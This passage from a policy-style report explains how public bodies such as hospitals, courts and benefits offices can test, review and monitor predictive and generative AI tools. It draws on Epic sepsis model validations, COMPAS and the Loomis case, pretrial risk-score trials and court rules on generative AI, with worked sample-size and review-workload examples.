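University of Michigan researchers measured an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, well below Epic's own figures. Much of the gap came from how each defined sepsis. Epic used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A hospital could have believed Epic's figures and still bought a model that added little to what its doctors already knew.

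Harris Health, which runs two public hospitals in Houston, switched on the first version of Epic's sepsis model in December 2022. By then the Michigan results had been public for more than a year, and Epic had released a second version the month before. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the first version on 145,885 emergency visits, using the alert threshold that Epic recommended. When they counted only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, the model's sensitivity was 14.7%, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Half of the 2,253 patients who had both an alert and sepsis got the alert after the sepsis had started.

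The specificity was 95.3%, which sounds much better. But when the researchers simulated an alert that fired at random, its specificity was 95.5%.

Epic's second version dealt with several of the criticisms. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues found that it beat the first version at all four of the health systems they studied. Between 13% and 26% of its alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. But all four had tuned the model before using it, so the study does not show how well it would work at a small hospital that used it untuned. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

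### Why results change from place to place

The model's accuracy may vary between hospitals partly because their patients differ. Ostermayer and colleagues point out that most of the Houston patients were Hispanic or Black and many were poor, and that Epic had probably built the model on a different population. They didn't compare the model's accuracy across ethnic groups, so this explanation is plausible but untested. In Wong and colleagues' study, the second version did better at sites where a larger share of sepsis cases began before or soon after arrival, and worse at the two large referral centres, which treat more complicated cases.

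A hospital's routines also affect how well the model works. The second version gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis already met the definition within that hour and had no blood count, so the model could not have warned anyone about them. At Emory, the figure was 10%. The model could do worse than at either site in a small hospital with a slow laboratory, and the hospital could not learn this from the vendor's test results.

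Fraud models have a similar weakness. If a vendor trained its model on claims that investigators in three cities chose to check, the model may partly have learned whom those investigators suspected. Investigators in another municipality may have different habits, and claimants there may have different jobs.

Evidence on small and remote places is limited. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2025) found only 26 relevant studies published since 2010. Two of them compared a model's performance on urban and rural data. The differences were not always significant, but where they were, the model did better in the urban population.

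### How to run a local evaluation

The tester first has to choose the outcome that the system should predict. For a fraud model, this could be an investigator's suspicion, an order to repay or a court's finding of fraud. Someone who misreads a form may have to repay money without having committed fraud, so a vendor that counts repayments will report more "fraud" than one that counts convictions. A court has a similar choice between new arrests and new convictions, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. The public body should write down its choice before it sees any results, so that nobody can pick the definition that makes the product look best.

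Testing a system against the wrong outcome can hide discrimination. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites a widely used US health care algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. The algorithm predicted what patients would cost, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A test that checked only whether it predicted costs correctly would have missed the problem.

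Some outcomes are missing altogether. A municipality can fill part of the gap by investigating a random sample of claims, but a court cannot observe whether a defendant it kept in jail would have reoffended if released. Even the sepsis studies have this gap, because they counted a patient as septic only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If both the doctor and the model overlooked a patient, the study did not count that as a miss.

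The quickest test uses past cases. The municipality gives the vendor last year's claims without the investigators' findings, then compares the system's scores with those findings. The main danger is that the records contain information that nobody had at the time. For example, the first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun to suspect an infection. The tester should give the system only what staff knew when they would have used the score.

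A *silent run* avoids this problem. The system scores current cases, but staff don't see the scores until the test is over. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) recommends using a silent run to check subgroups and to estimate how many alerts staff will get. An NHS hospital trust in England tested chest X-ray software this way, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026). Radiologists could not see the software's output, so it could not affect patient care. The trust used the results to decide how to configure the software.

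The silent run should come before launch. Once doctors see an alert, they may order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, so an alert can look correct because of the orders it prompted. A silent run is also hard to arrange after launch. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review which found that silent trials vary widely and that no formal guidance exists for them.

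The tester also has to decide what to count. When Wong and colleagues evaluated the second Epic model once per hospital visit, it had an AUROC of 0.92 at MetroHealth, and 20% of its alerts were correct. When they evaluated every score on whether sepsis began within the next four hours, the AUROC was 0.86, and only 2% of high scores were correct. Both sets of figures are accurate, but the first is more relevant to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the second to a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert now. Many researchers judge such models per patient, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), so a buyer should check how a published figure was calculated before comparing it with its own.

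Next, the tester breaks the errors down by group, counting missed cases and false alarms separately. Even a big hospital can have few cases in some groups. MetroHealth contributed 103,818 visits to Wong and colleagues' study, but only 30 of its sepsis cases were in Asian patients. With the model set to catch 60% of cases, chance alone could move that group's result by almost 18 percentage points in either direction.

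The last step is to set the threshold. Suppose a hospital runs an alert silently for 100 days, during which it has 5,000 visits and 100 cases of sepsis:

| Threshold score | Alerts a day | Cases caught, out of 100 | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 80 | 9% |
| 20 | 5 | 65 | 13% |
| 30 | 2 | 44 | 22% |

If the nurses have time to check five patients a day, the hospital should start with a threshold of 20. Lowering it to 10 would catch 15 more cases, with about 26 extra false alarms for each one. The clinicians may think that worthwhile, but the hospital would then have to find the staff time. The chosen threshold will probably do slightly worse on new patients than in the table, because it was chosen to suit the patients in the table. If the hospital has enough cases, it should set some aside to check the choice.

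### How many US hospitals test their models

The best data on how often public bodies test AI come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey, which covers public and private hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises an analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues of 2,425 hospitals' answers for 2023. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

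In 2024, 71% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% had done so for bias, according to a September 2025 brief from ONC, the US government's health IT office. The brief's headline figures are higher, at 82% and 74%, because they include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models.

The brief also gives rates by type of hospital, which appear to use the stricter count:

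| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |

In 2023, 55% of government-owned hospitals and 60% of non-profits tested their systems for accuracy. The gap grew from 5 points to 19 in a year, almost entirely because more non-profits tested. Independent hospitals, which have no parent organisation to do the work, were the least likely to test.

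These rates probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. Hospitals reported on themselves, and nobody checked their answers. The survey asked whether someone had evaluated the models with data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could say yes because its parent company had tested the model in a city. It did not ask how many cases the test included or what the hospital did with the results. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. ONC weighted the answers for characteristics such as size and ownership, but hospitals more interested in technology may have been more likely to respond, and the weighting can't correct for that. Among respondents, 15% did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested for bias.

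Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models tested more often, which Nong and colleagues attribute to building and testing requiring similar skills. The hospitals that depend most on a vendor's figures are therefore the least likely to check them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that the team's suggested reasons for not testing include cost, a lack of technical capacity, and a belief that nobody requires it. Reviewers who refused to approve untested high-risk systems would address that last reason at little cost.

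The latest analysis of the survey, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), has no newer national figures on testing. It found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most often to write notes from recordings of appointments, but the 2024 questions on evaluation covered only predictive models. Courts and municipalities have no comparable national survey.

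### Why a small body may not have enough cases

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a model really catches about 80% of cases, as its vendor says, and wants the answer to within 5 percentage points. The usual formula for 95% confidence gives the number of true cases it needs:

1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

These have to be people who really had sepsis or really committed fraud. If 2% of records are true cases, the buyer needs 246 ÷ 0.02 = 12,300 records. Smaller tests give vaguer answers:

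| True cases | Records needed at 2% | Margin of error around 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,250 | ±16 points |
| 50 | 2,500 | ±11 points |
| 100 | 5,000 | ±8 points |
| 246 | 12,300 | ±5 points |

Comparing the model's accuracy across groups takes more data. Suppose the model misses 20% of cases in one group and 30% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the buyer needs about 294 true cases in each group. If 2% of records are true cases and the groups are the same size, that means 29,400 records in total. If one group makes up a tenth of the population, the total rises to roughly 80,000.

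Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, concluded that a test needs at least 100 true cases and ideally 200 or more. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that using simulation to tailor the sample size to the model was more reliable than applying a general rule like this. Choosing a simpler product doesn't reduce the number of cases needed, because the required size of the test doesn't depend on the model's complexity (*Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, 2026).

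The municipality with 8,000 benefit claims a year has about 160 fraudulent ones if the rate is 2%. It would find 246 in about a year and a half, but only if it thoroughly investigated every claim. If it used all of its 400 yearly investigations on claims picked at random, it would find about eight cases of fraud a year and need 31 years to reach 246. With more money, it could hire more investigators and get there sooner.

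Money would not help a town with 500 claims a year, of which about ten are fraudulent. Even if it investigated all of them, it would need almost 25 years to collect 246, and the vendor would have replaced the model many times by then. A rural hospital with 3,000 visits a year and 60 cases of sepsis would need four years. Both could add older records, but forms, benefit rules and treatments change, so the oldest cases may be of little use for judging how the model will work now. Researchers mentioned a shortage of reliable data in 13 of the studies that Brown and Davis reviewed, and a shortage of data scientists in 8.

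Even a famous hospital can have too few cases for some local tests if it is specialised. London's Great Ormond Street children's hospital silently tested a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. The test covered 1,052 admissions in six months, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026). That is plenty for checking predictions of length of stay, since every patient has one, but it would include only about 21 cases of anything that affects 2% of patients.

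California's rules for courts make some allowance for agencies with few cases. The state requires agencies that use a risk score to advise on releasing defendants before trial to validate it at least every three years, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. A draft of the law on LegiScan let an agency without its own data use data from a similar part of the state. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, also ran validation studies of four such tools across a range of counties. Results from elsewhere can show a small county that a tool is generally weak, but not that it fails in that county in particular. The county may never find that out unless it pools its cases with those of other buyers.

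### What a small test can still catch

A small body can still detect a very bad model. Suppose a hospital has 20 past cases of sepsis and a vendor promises that its model will catch 80%. The hospital decides in advance to reject the model if it catches fewer than 12. A model that does catch 80% would fail this test about 1% of the time. One that catches a third of cases, as the first Epic model did at Michigan, would pass about 1% of the time. The test is poor at detecting smaller shortfalls, since a model that catches 70% would pass almost 90% of the time. A failure is therefore a good reason not to buy, but a pass means only that the model is probably not terrible.

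The same 20 cases can show whether the alerts come too late. A nurse can look up when each patient first received antibiotics and compare that with the time of the alert. If most alerts came after the antibiotics, the model could be accurate and still useless, and the hospital doesn't need a larger sample to see the problem. The hospital can also count how many patients got no score, for example because a blood test wasn't ready.

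False alarms are easier to measure than misses, because there are far more people without the condition than with it. A town that scores 1,000 old claims, 980 of them honest, can measure a false alarm rate of around 10% to within 2 percentage points. It can often compare false alarm rates between groups too. The imaginary vendor that properly filled in its disclosures reported flagging 3% of honest claimants born in the country and 7% of those born abroad. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 465 honest claimants in each group. If a tenth of claimants were born abroad, the municipality with 8,000 claims a year would have enough in seven months.

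The municipality would not have to investigate every claim. Since about 98% of claimants are honest, the share of each group that the model flags is a reasonable first estimate of the model's false positive rate for that group. This estimate could mislead if fraud were much more common in one group, so the municipality should investigate a sample of the flagged claims before it draws a conclusion. But it would already know, without needing a data scientist, that the model flags the groups at different rates, and could ask the vendor why.

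A court can test a drafting tool on closed cases. Suppose a clerk has it draft rulings in 30 of them and checks every citation. If the tool invents a citation in one draft in ten, the clerk has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If it does so in one draft in a hundred, the chance is only 26%, so 30 clean drafts would not justify using the tool's drafts unchecked. The court should pick recent or unpublished cases, because the tool's language model may have been trained on published rulings and could do better on them than on a new case.

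## Having staff check individual outputs

Even a system that does well in testing will be wrong about some people, and laws and contracts usually rely on staff to notice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on this kind of review. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion. The other seven, including the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human review without defining it precisely.

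Lawmakers probably like this safeguard because it works with any product, needs no access to the model, and lets someone consider facts that the model doesn't use. It also looks free because the reviewer is already on the payroll.

A caseworker who checks benefit claims flagged by a fraud model needs enough time to open each file. The caseworker also needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as payslips, because someone who sees only a score can't do much except agree with it. The caseworker must be free to clear a claimant without falling behind on a target or annoying a manager. Caseworkers also need to hear how earlier cases turned out, because they could repeat the same mistake for years if successful appeals go to another department.

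Some errors don't show up in a single file. A caseworker who reads one claim at a time cannot see that a model flags people born abroad twice as often as everyone else. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the detectability of errors among the conditions for effective oversight.

A buyer can put some of these needs into the contract. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, suggest a clause requiring that staff can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. They also suggest having the people who will use the system try it on realistic cases before the buyer accepts it, because an override button may be unusable under time pressure. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on whether such clauses work, but the log is still worth having because it lets staff check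 later whether the recommendation or the final decision was right.

### What *Loomis* asks of judges

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated him high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because COMPAS's vendor, Northpointe, treated its formula as a trade secret.

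The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he could at least check the answers about his criminal record that went into the scores, and that the sentencing judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But the court limited how judges may use them. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

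Any report that contains a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings. They tell the judge that:

- the vendor keeps the formula secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- its makers designed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

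A small court can afford all of this, but the warnings don't help a judge much in assessing a particular defendant. A judge who reads that the tool may overrate minority offenders' risk still doesn't know whether this defendant's 8 out of 10 should be a 6. One concurring justice wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, but acknowledged that trial courts have few resources. The same justice admitted that the supreme court had not understood COMPAS. The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief about it.

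Another concurring opinion said that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it. Green thinks this makes no sense, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so one that may not change any is not worth having. The objection is slightly too strong, since the ruling lets scores influence the conditions of probation, but it is hard to answer as applied to the sentence itself.

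A court with few staff can usefully check the inputs. Loomis's report said he had been arrested 12 times. A clerk can compare a number like that with the court's own records in a few minutes, even if nobody outside the company knows how heavily the system weights it.

### How judges respond to pretrial scores

The best field evidence is about a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges who decide whether to release people after arrest. The PSA scores people using their age and eight facts about their criminal history, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

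Researchers ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Court staff calculated the score for every case, but judges saw it in only some cases, chosen in effect at random (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files, without a hearing or any argument from lawyers.

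The Dane County figures below come from interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). In both places, the choice was between release without payment and cash bail.

| Judge's decision | Dane, score hidden | Dane, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
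| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Seeing the score raised judges' agreement with the tool by about six percentage points in both trials, so they were hardly approving its recommendations automatically. In Utah, judges mostly decided independently of the tool. Among people it would have released, they imposed cash bail on 80% when they could not see the recommendation and on 72% when they could.

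Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges in Dane County the score did not noticeably change their error rate. They counted a decision as wrong if a judge required bail from someone who would have caused no trouble, or released someone who then missed court or was arrested again. The score on its own tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended bail for too many people who would not have offended.

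The Utah figures cannot show which overrides were right, because nobody knows what the people who got cash bail would have done without it. Judges look worse in studies Green cites from several other US jurisdictions, where they often overrode recommendations to release and made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a 2018 study found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their earlier habits, so a court that checked only the first few months could misjudge how its judges use the tool.

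A small court could copy the Dane County design cheaply by hiding the score in half its cases. But the Dane County study had about 1,900 cases, and its margin of error on the change in agreement was about 4 percentage points. With 200 cases, the margin would be about 12 points, too wide to detect an effect of this size.

### Court rules on generative AI

The output of drafting tools needs a different kind of checking, because the reviewer has to read text and look up sources. Several court systems now have rules for such checks, and most leave the checking to whoever uses the tool.

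California's approach is probably the easiest for a small court to adopt, because a court can comply by copying the state's model policy word for word. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) required every court that allows generative AI to have a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must require staff to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI material and correct errors. A separate standard says that judges "should" do the same for their own rulings, including with material that others prepared for them.

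The US federal courts' interim guidance goes further on verification. In a letter to the Senate, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) said that the guidance recommends independently verifying all AI output, cautions against delegating decisions to AI, and encourages courts to define which tasks staff may use approved tools for. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers clerks and support staff as well as judges. The lead judge for AI said that it reinforces judges' personal responsibility for everything produced in their name, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025). Quebec has issued common guidelines for all its courts, as Carolino (2026) reported in *Quebec courts announce common guidelines for judges’ use of generative AI*.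 The guidelines cover municipal courts, so each one doesn't have to write its own.

Shared rules spare a small court from drafting its own, but its staff still have to spend hours checking outputs. California's rule makes no exception for courts with few staff. This matters because 76% of US state courts are limited-jurisdiction courts, which serve local communities and are often short of resources, according to the State Justice Institute's *NCSC to Bring AI Solutions to Rural Courts*. Training is patchy too. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reported that the National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts, knew of no state court system that required AI training for judicial officers. The center's *Guidance for implementing AI in courts* suggests starting with low-risk tasks such as summarising documents.

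Better-staffed courts have also made mistakes. In October 2025 two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing errors, including misidentified people and incorrect quotations of state law. According to *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026), both said the drafts had skipped their chambers' usual review. So the problem was that nobody had applied the existing review process. A small court could adopt a simple rule that a named person must open every cited source and initial each AI draft before it goes out.

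The court should include checking time when it decides whether a tool saves time. If a draft has 25 citations and each takes four minutes to check, the checking takes an hour and 40 minutes, so the tool is worthwhile only if it saves more than that in writing.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that people are bad at overseeing algorithms, and that requiring them to do it can therefore make things worse. The requirement reassures the public and lawmakers that a flawed system is safe to use. It also lets a vendor sell a system as more accurate than the staff, then shift the blame for a mistake to the staff because they had the final say.

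Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and the department disciplined the detective, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible than the detective.

Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that its reviewers improve decisions, and get public approval before using it. If a system needs so many overrides that nobody trusts it to run alone, the agency should fix it or stop using it.

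The argument about blame holds even if reviewers are fairly good, because a competent caseworker still didn't choose the model. It also gives small buyers a useful rule against accepting human review as an answer to a question about error rates. One vendor that filled in the AI FactSheet gave roughly that answer when asked about bias.

The claim that people oversee algorithms badly is less settled. Green's evidence includes London police officers who believed facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

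But much of the research involves people with little reason to care whether their answers are right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies showing *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine, used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker bias, and four found none. The Dane County judges fit this pattern. It may not apply to an overworked clerk, who may lack the time to check outputs properly even with the right expertise.

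### Making reviewers less likely to defer

Explanations often fail to stop staff from relying too much on an AI's answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. So a drafting tool that links each quotation to the exact page of a judgment should help a clerk. A fraud score with a list of weighted factors probably won't help a caseworker much, because they still have to read the file.

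Explanations may help more with fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested them on AI-assisted parole decisions and found that they improved fairness. However, the experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, and people also agree more often with an AI that gives good advice.

Reviewers could also commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Researchers call measures like this *cognitive forcing*, and in some experiments they have reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations have. But *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three such measures all failed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the measures that cut over-reliance the most were often the ones users found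 frustrating or cumbersome. A court could still try having the judge note a provisional bail decision before opening the score, which would cost little.

Some agencies unintentionally discourage staff from disagreeing with an AI system. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose child welfare staff use a risk score, has required written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier than overriding, and the labelling experiment suggests that even a little extra effort matters. Asking staff for a one-line reason whether they agree or override would be fairer to people whose scores are wrong.

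A small body can test whether its reviewers notice errors. A supervisor can plant 20 known errors, such as a wrong income figure or an invented citation, among a few weeks' cases and count how many the reviewers catch. If the pass mark is 15, reviewers who catch 90% of errors would fail about 1% of the time, and reviewers who catch half would pass about 2% of the time. The supervisor has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before it can affect anyone.

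### Reviewing 200 flagged cases a day

Suppose a county benefits office has software that flags 200 claims a day, and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all takes almost 17 hours of staff time a day. If a person can do this work carefully for six hours a day, the office needs nearly three people who do nothing else. If it has only one, that person has less than two minutes for each claim, which is too little for a proper review.

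Now suppose that 10% of the flags are wrong, and that 40 of the 200 would stop someone's payments while the other 160 only trigger a letter asking for a document. If the errors are spread evenly, the office has these choices:

| What staff review | Claims a day | Staff time a day | Wrong flags nobody looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 16 h 40 min | 0 |
| A random tenth | 20 | 1 h 40 min | 18 |
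| Flags that would stop payments | 40 | 3 h 20 min | 16 |
| Those 40 and a random tenth of the rest | 56 | 4 h 40 min | about 14 |

The zero in the first row is too low, because reviewers miss some wrong flags. If they catch 60% of the ones they look at, eight a day still get through.

Checking a random tenth of the flagged claims is enough to learn how often the software is wrong. After four weeks the office would have reviewed 400 claims, and could estimate a 10% error rate to within 3 percentage points. But this helps few of the people wrongly flagged, since 18 of the 20 wrong flags each day still go ahead. Checking only a tenth may also be illegal in the EU if the software itself stops the payments, because data protection law restricts significant decisions that no human takes part in.

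Sorting by stakes protects the people with the most to lose, as long as the office judges the stakes correctly. A letter asking for a payslip looks harmless, but a claimant who misses it may lose their benefit a month later. Such misjudgments are a good reason to keep sampling the low-stakes group, and they make the last row of the table the most sensible choice for an office that can't review everything.

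The office could also review the cases that the system is least sure about, if the system can identify them. Products differ in how well they do this, even when their accuracy is similar. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 200 cases a day, the first would require six and a half hours of review and the second five.

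None of these approaches covers the claims that the software didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checking in the US food assistance programme. Reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target when the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases brought 25 to the target even when the AI flagged just 60% of those errors. The rates are assumptions, so the exact numbers don't matter much, but an office with a few hours to spare should probably use some of them to check claims that the software didn't flag.

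## Monitoring the system and correcting or stopping it

Staff who check outputs one at a time can miss a gradual decline in accuracy, because each wrong answer looks like an isolated mistake. A public body has to count wrong answers over time to notice the decline. It also has to decide beforehand what it will do if the counts get worse, so that it can limit the damage.

### What changes after launch

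The people a system deals with may change. The imaginary fraud model classifies 90% of fraudulent claims and 90% of honest ones correctly. When 2% of claims are fraudulent, 16% of its flags are correct. If the fraud rate falls to 1%, only 8% of its flags will be correct, although the model is the same. Real changes can be much larger. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) points out that international enrolment at Ontario's colleges grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019, and that the Canadian government capped student visas in 2024. A model trained on earlier students there would now be scoring a different intake.

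Staff also change how they use a system. Caseworkers who opened every flagged file in the first month may only skim the files in the sixth. Or a manager may decide whose payments to hold back by using a ranking meant for investigators.

A model changes when the vendor updates it, and an unchanged model can still go wrong if its data changes. Michigan's unemployment agency stored faxed forms in an archive that MiDAS, its fraud detection system, could not read. In one case an appeal judge found that MiDAS had never processed a claimant's faxed reply, according to a Detroit Free Press investigation reprinted in Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

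### A minimal routine

Nobody has established what a small body's monitoring should include. Even in medicine, where researchers have studied the question most, there is little specific guidance. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of the research on clinical AI. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after launch, but had no standard methods or thresholds for action, and little evidence from systems in routine use. The routine below is therefore a reasonable minimum, but it has not been tested.

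| Check | What it can reveal | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of 20 finished cases a month | Frequent errors, whatever their cause | Rare errors, and errors that affect small groups |
| A complaints log | Harm that people can see, including rare kinds | Harm to people who don't know about a decision or don't complain |
| A count of overrides | Staff losing trust in the system, or no longer checking it | Errors that staff accept |
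| A retest after each update | Changes in the model | Changes in the population, the data feed or how staff work |

Suppose a municipality normally gets about 5% of its benefit decisions wrong, and it investigates whenever at least 4 of the 20 decisions it samples each month are wrong. It would get a false alarm about once every five years. If the error rate rose to 20%, it would have a 93% chance of noticing within three months. If the rate rose to only 10%, it would have a roughly 40% chance of still not noticing after six months. If a tenth of claimants were born abroad, the sample would include only about two of them a month, so the municipality should add up a year's results before comparing groups. The sample should include claims that the model did not flag.

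**The complaints log** should record successful appeals and returned letters as well as complaints. The staff who handle appeals often work in a different department from those who run the system, so somebody has to pass the results on. Three complaints with the same cause deserve a closer look even if the monthly sample shows no problems.

**The override count** can fall because the model has improved or because caseworkers have less time to check its flags. If three in four of a fraud model's flags are wrong, caseworkers who check properly should dismiss most of them. If they dismiss 70% one year and 30% the next, a supervisor can find out why by rechecking some of the flags they accepted.

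The retest can use the same 50 old or invented cases every time, so any difference in the scores must come from the model. Running them monthly would also reveal updates that the vendor didn't announce. The municipality should know the right answer in at least some of the cases, or it won't be able to tell whether a change in the scores is an improvement. This works less well for a drafting tool, whose wording can differ each time, so a court would have to check a fresh batch of citations instead.

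**A written trigger for suspension** sets out which check results require action. The municipality's might read: "If 4 of 20 sampled decisions are wrong, the reviewer investigates within a week. If 8 are wrong, or if the vendor cannot explain a change in the test scores, the reviewer switches the ranking off the same day. Investigators then choose claims at random until the reviewer approves the ranking's return in writing." The trigger should name a reviewer who does not run the benefits department, because a department that has reorganised its work around a system will be reluctant to give it up. The fallback must be lawful and staff must be able to carry it out, so the municipality should try it for a day before launch.

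### What a buyer can correct without access to the model

If monitoring shows that a model makes more errors about one group than another, the vendor can try to retrain it. If the vendor refuses, the buyer may be tempted to adjust the outputs itself, for example by applying different thresholds to different groups. McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of adjusting outputs on records from a public college in Ontario.

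The college buys software that predicts which new students will complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact those at risk. The researchers couldn't experiment on the college's live system, so they built a replica using the same kind of model and treated it as a product they could not inspect or retrain. Of the 168,550 student records they used, they set aside 42,138 to measure the results.

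If the system wrongly flags a student who would have done well, an adviser wastes time, but if it wrongly predicts that a struggling student will succeed, no adviser gets in touch.

None of the six methods consistently reduced the disparities between groups, and two of them favoured a group that was already ahead. Both treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students.

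To see what goes wrong, suppose a college has 60 domestic students, 20 of whom will struggle, and 40 international students, 10 of whom will struggle.

| | Domestic: predicted to succeed | Domestic: struggling students missed | International: predicted to succeed | International: struggling students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45 of 60 (75%) | 8 of 20 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 6 of 10 |
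| After "helping" the smaller group | 45 of 60 (75%) | 8 of 20 | 38 of 40 (95%) | 8 of 10 |
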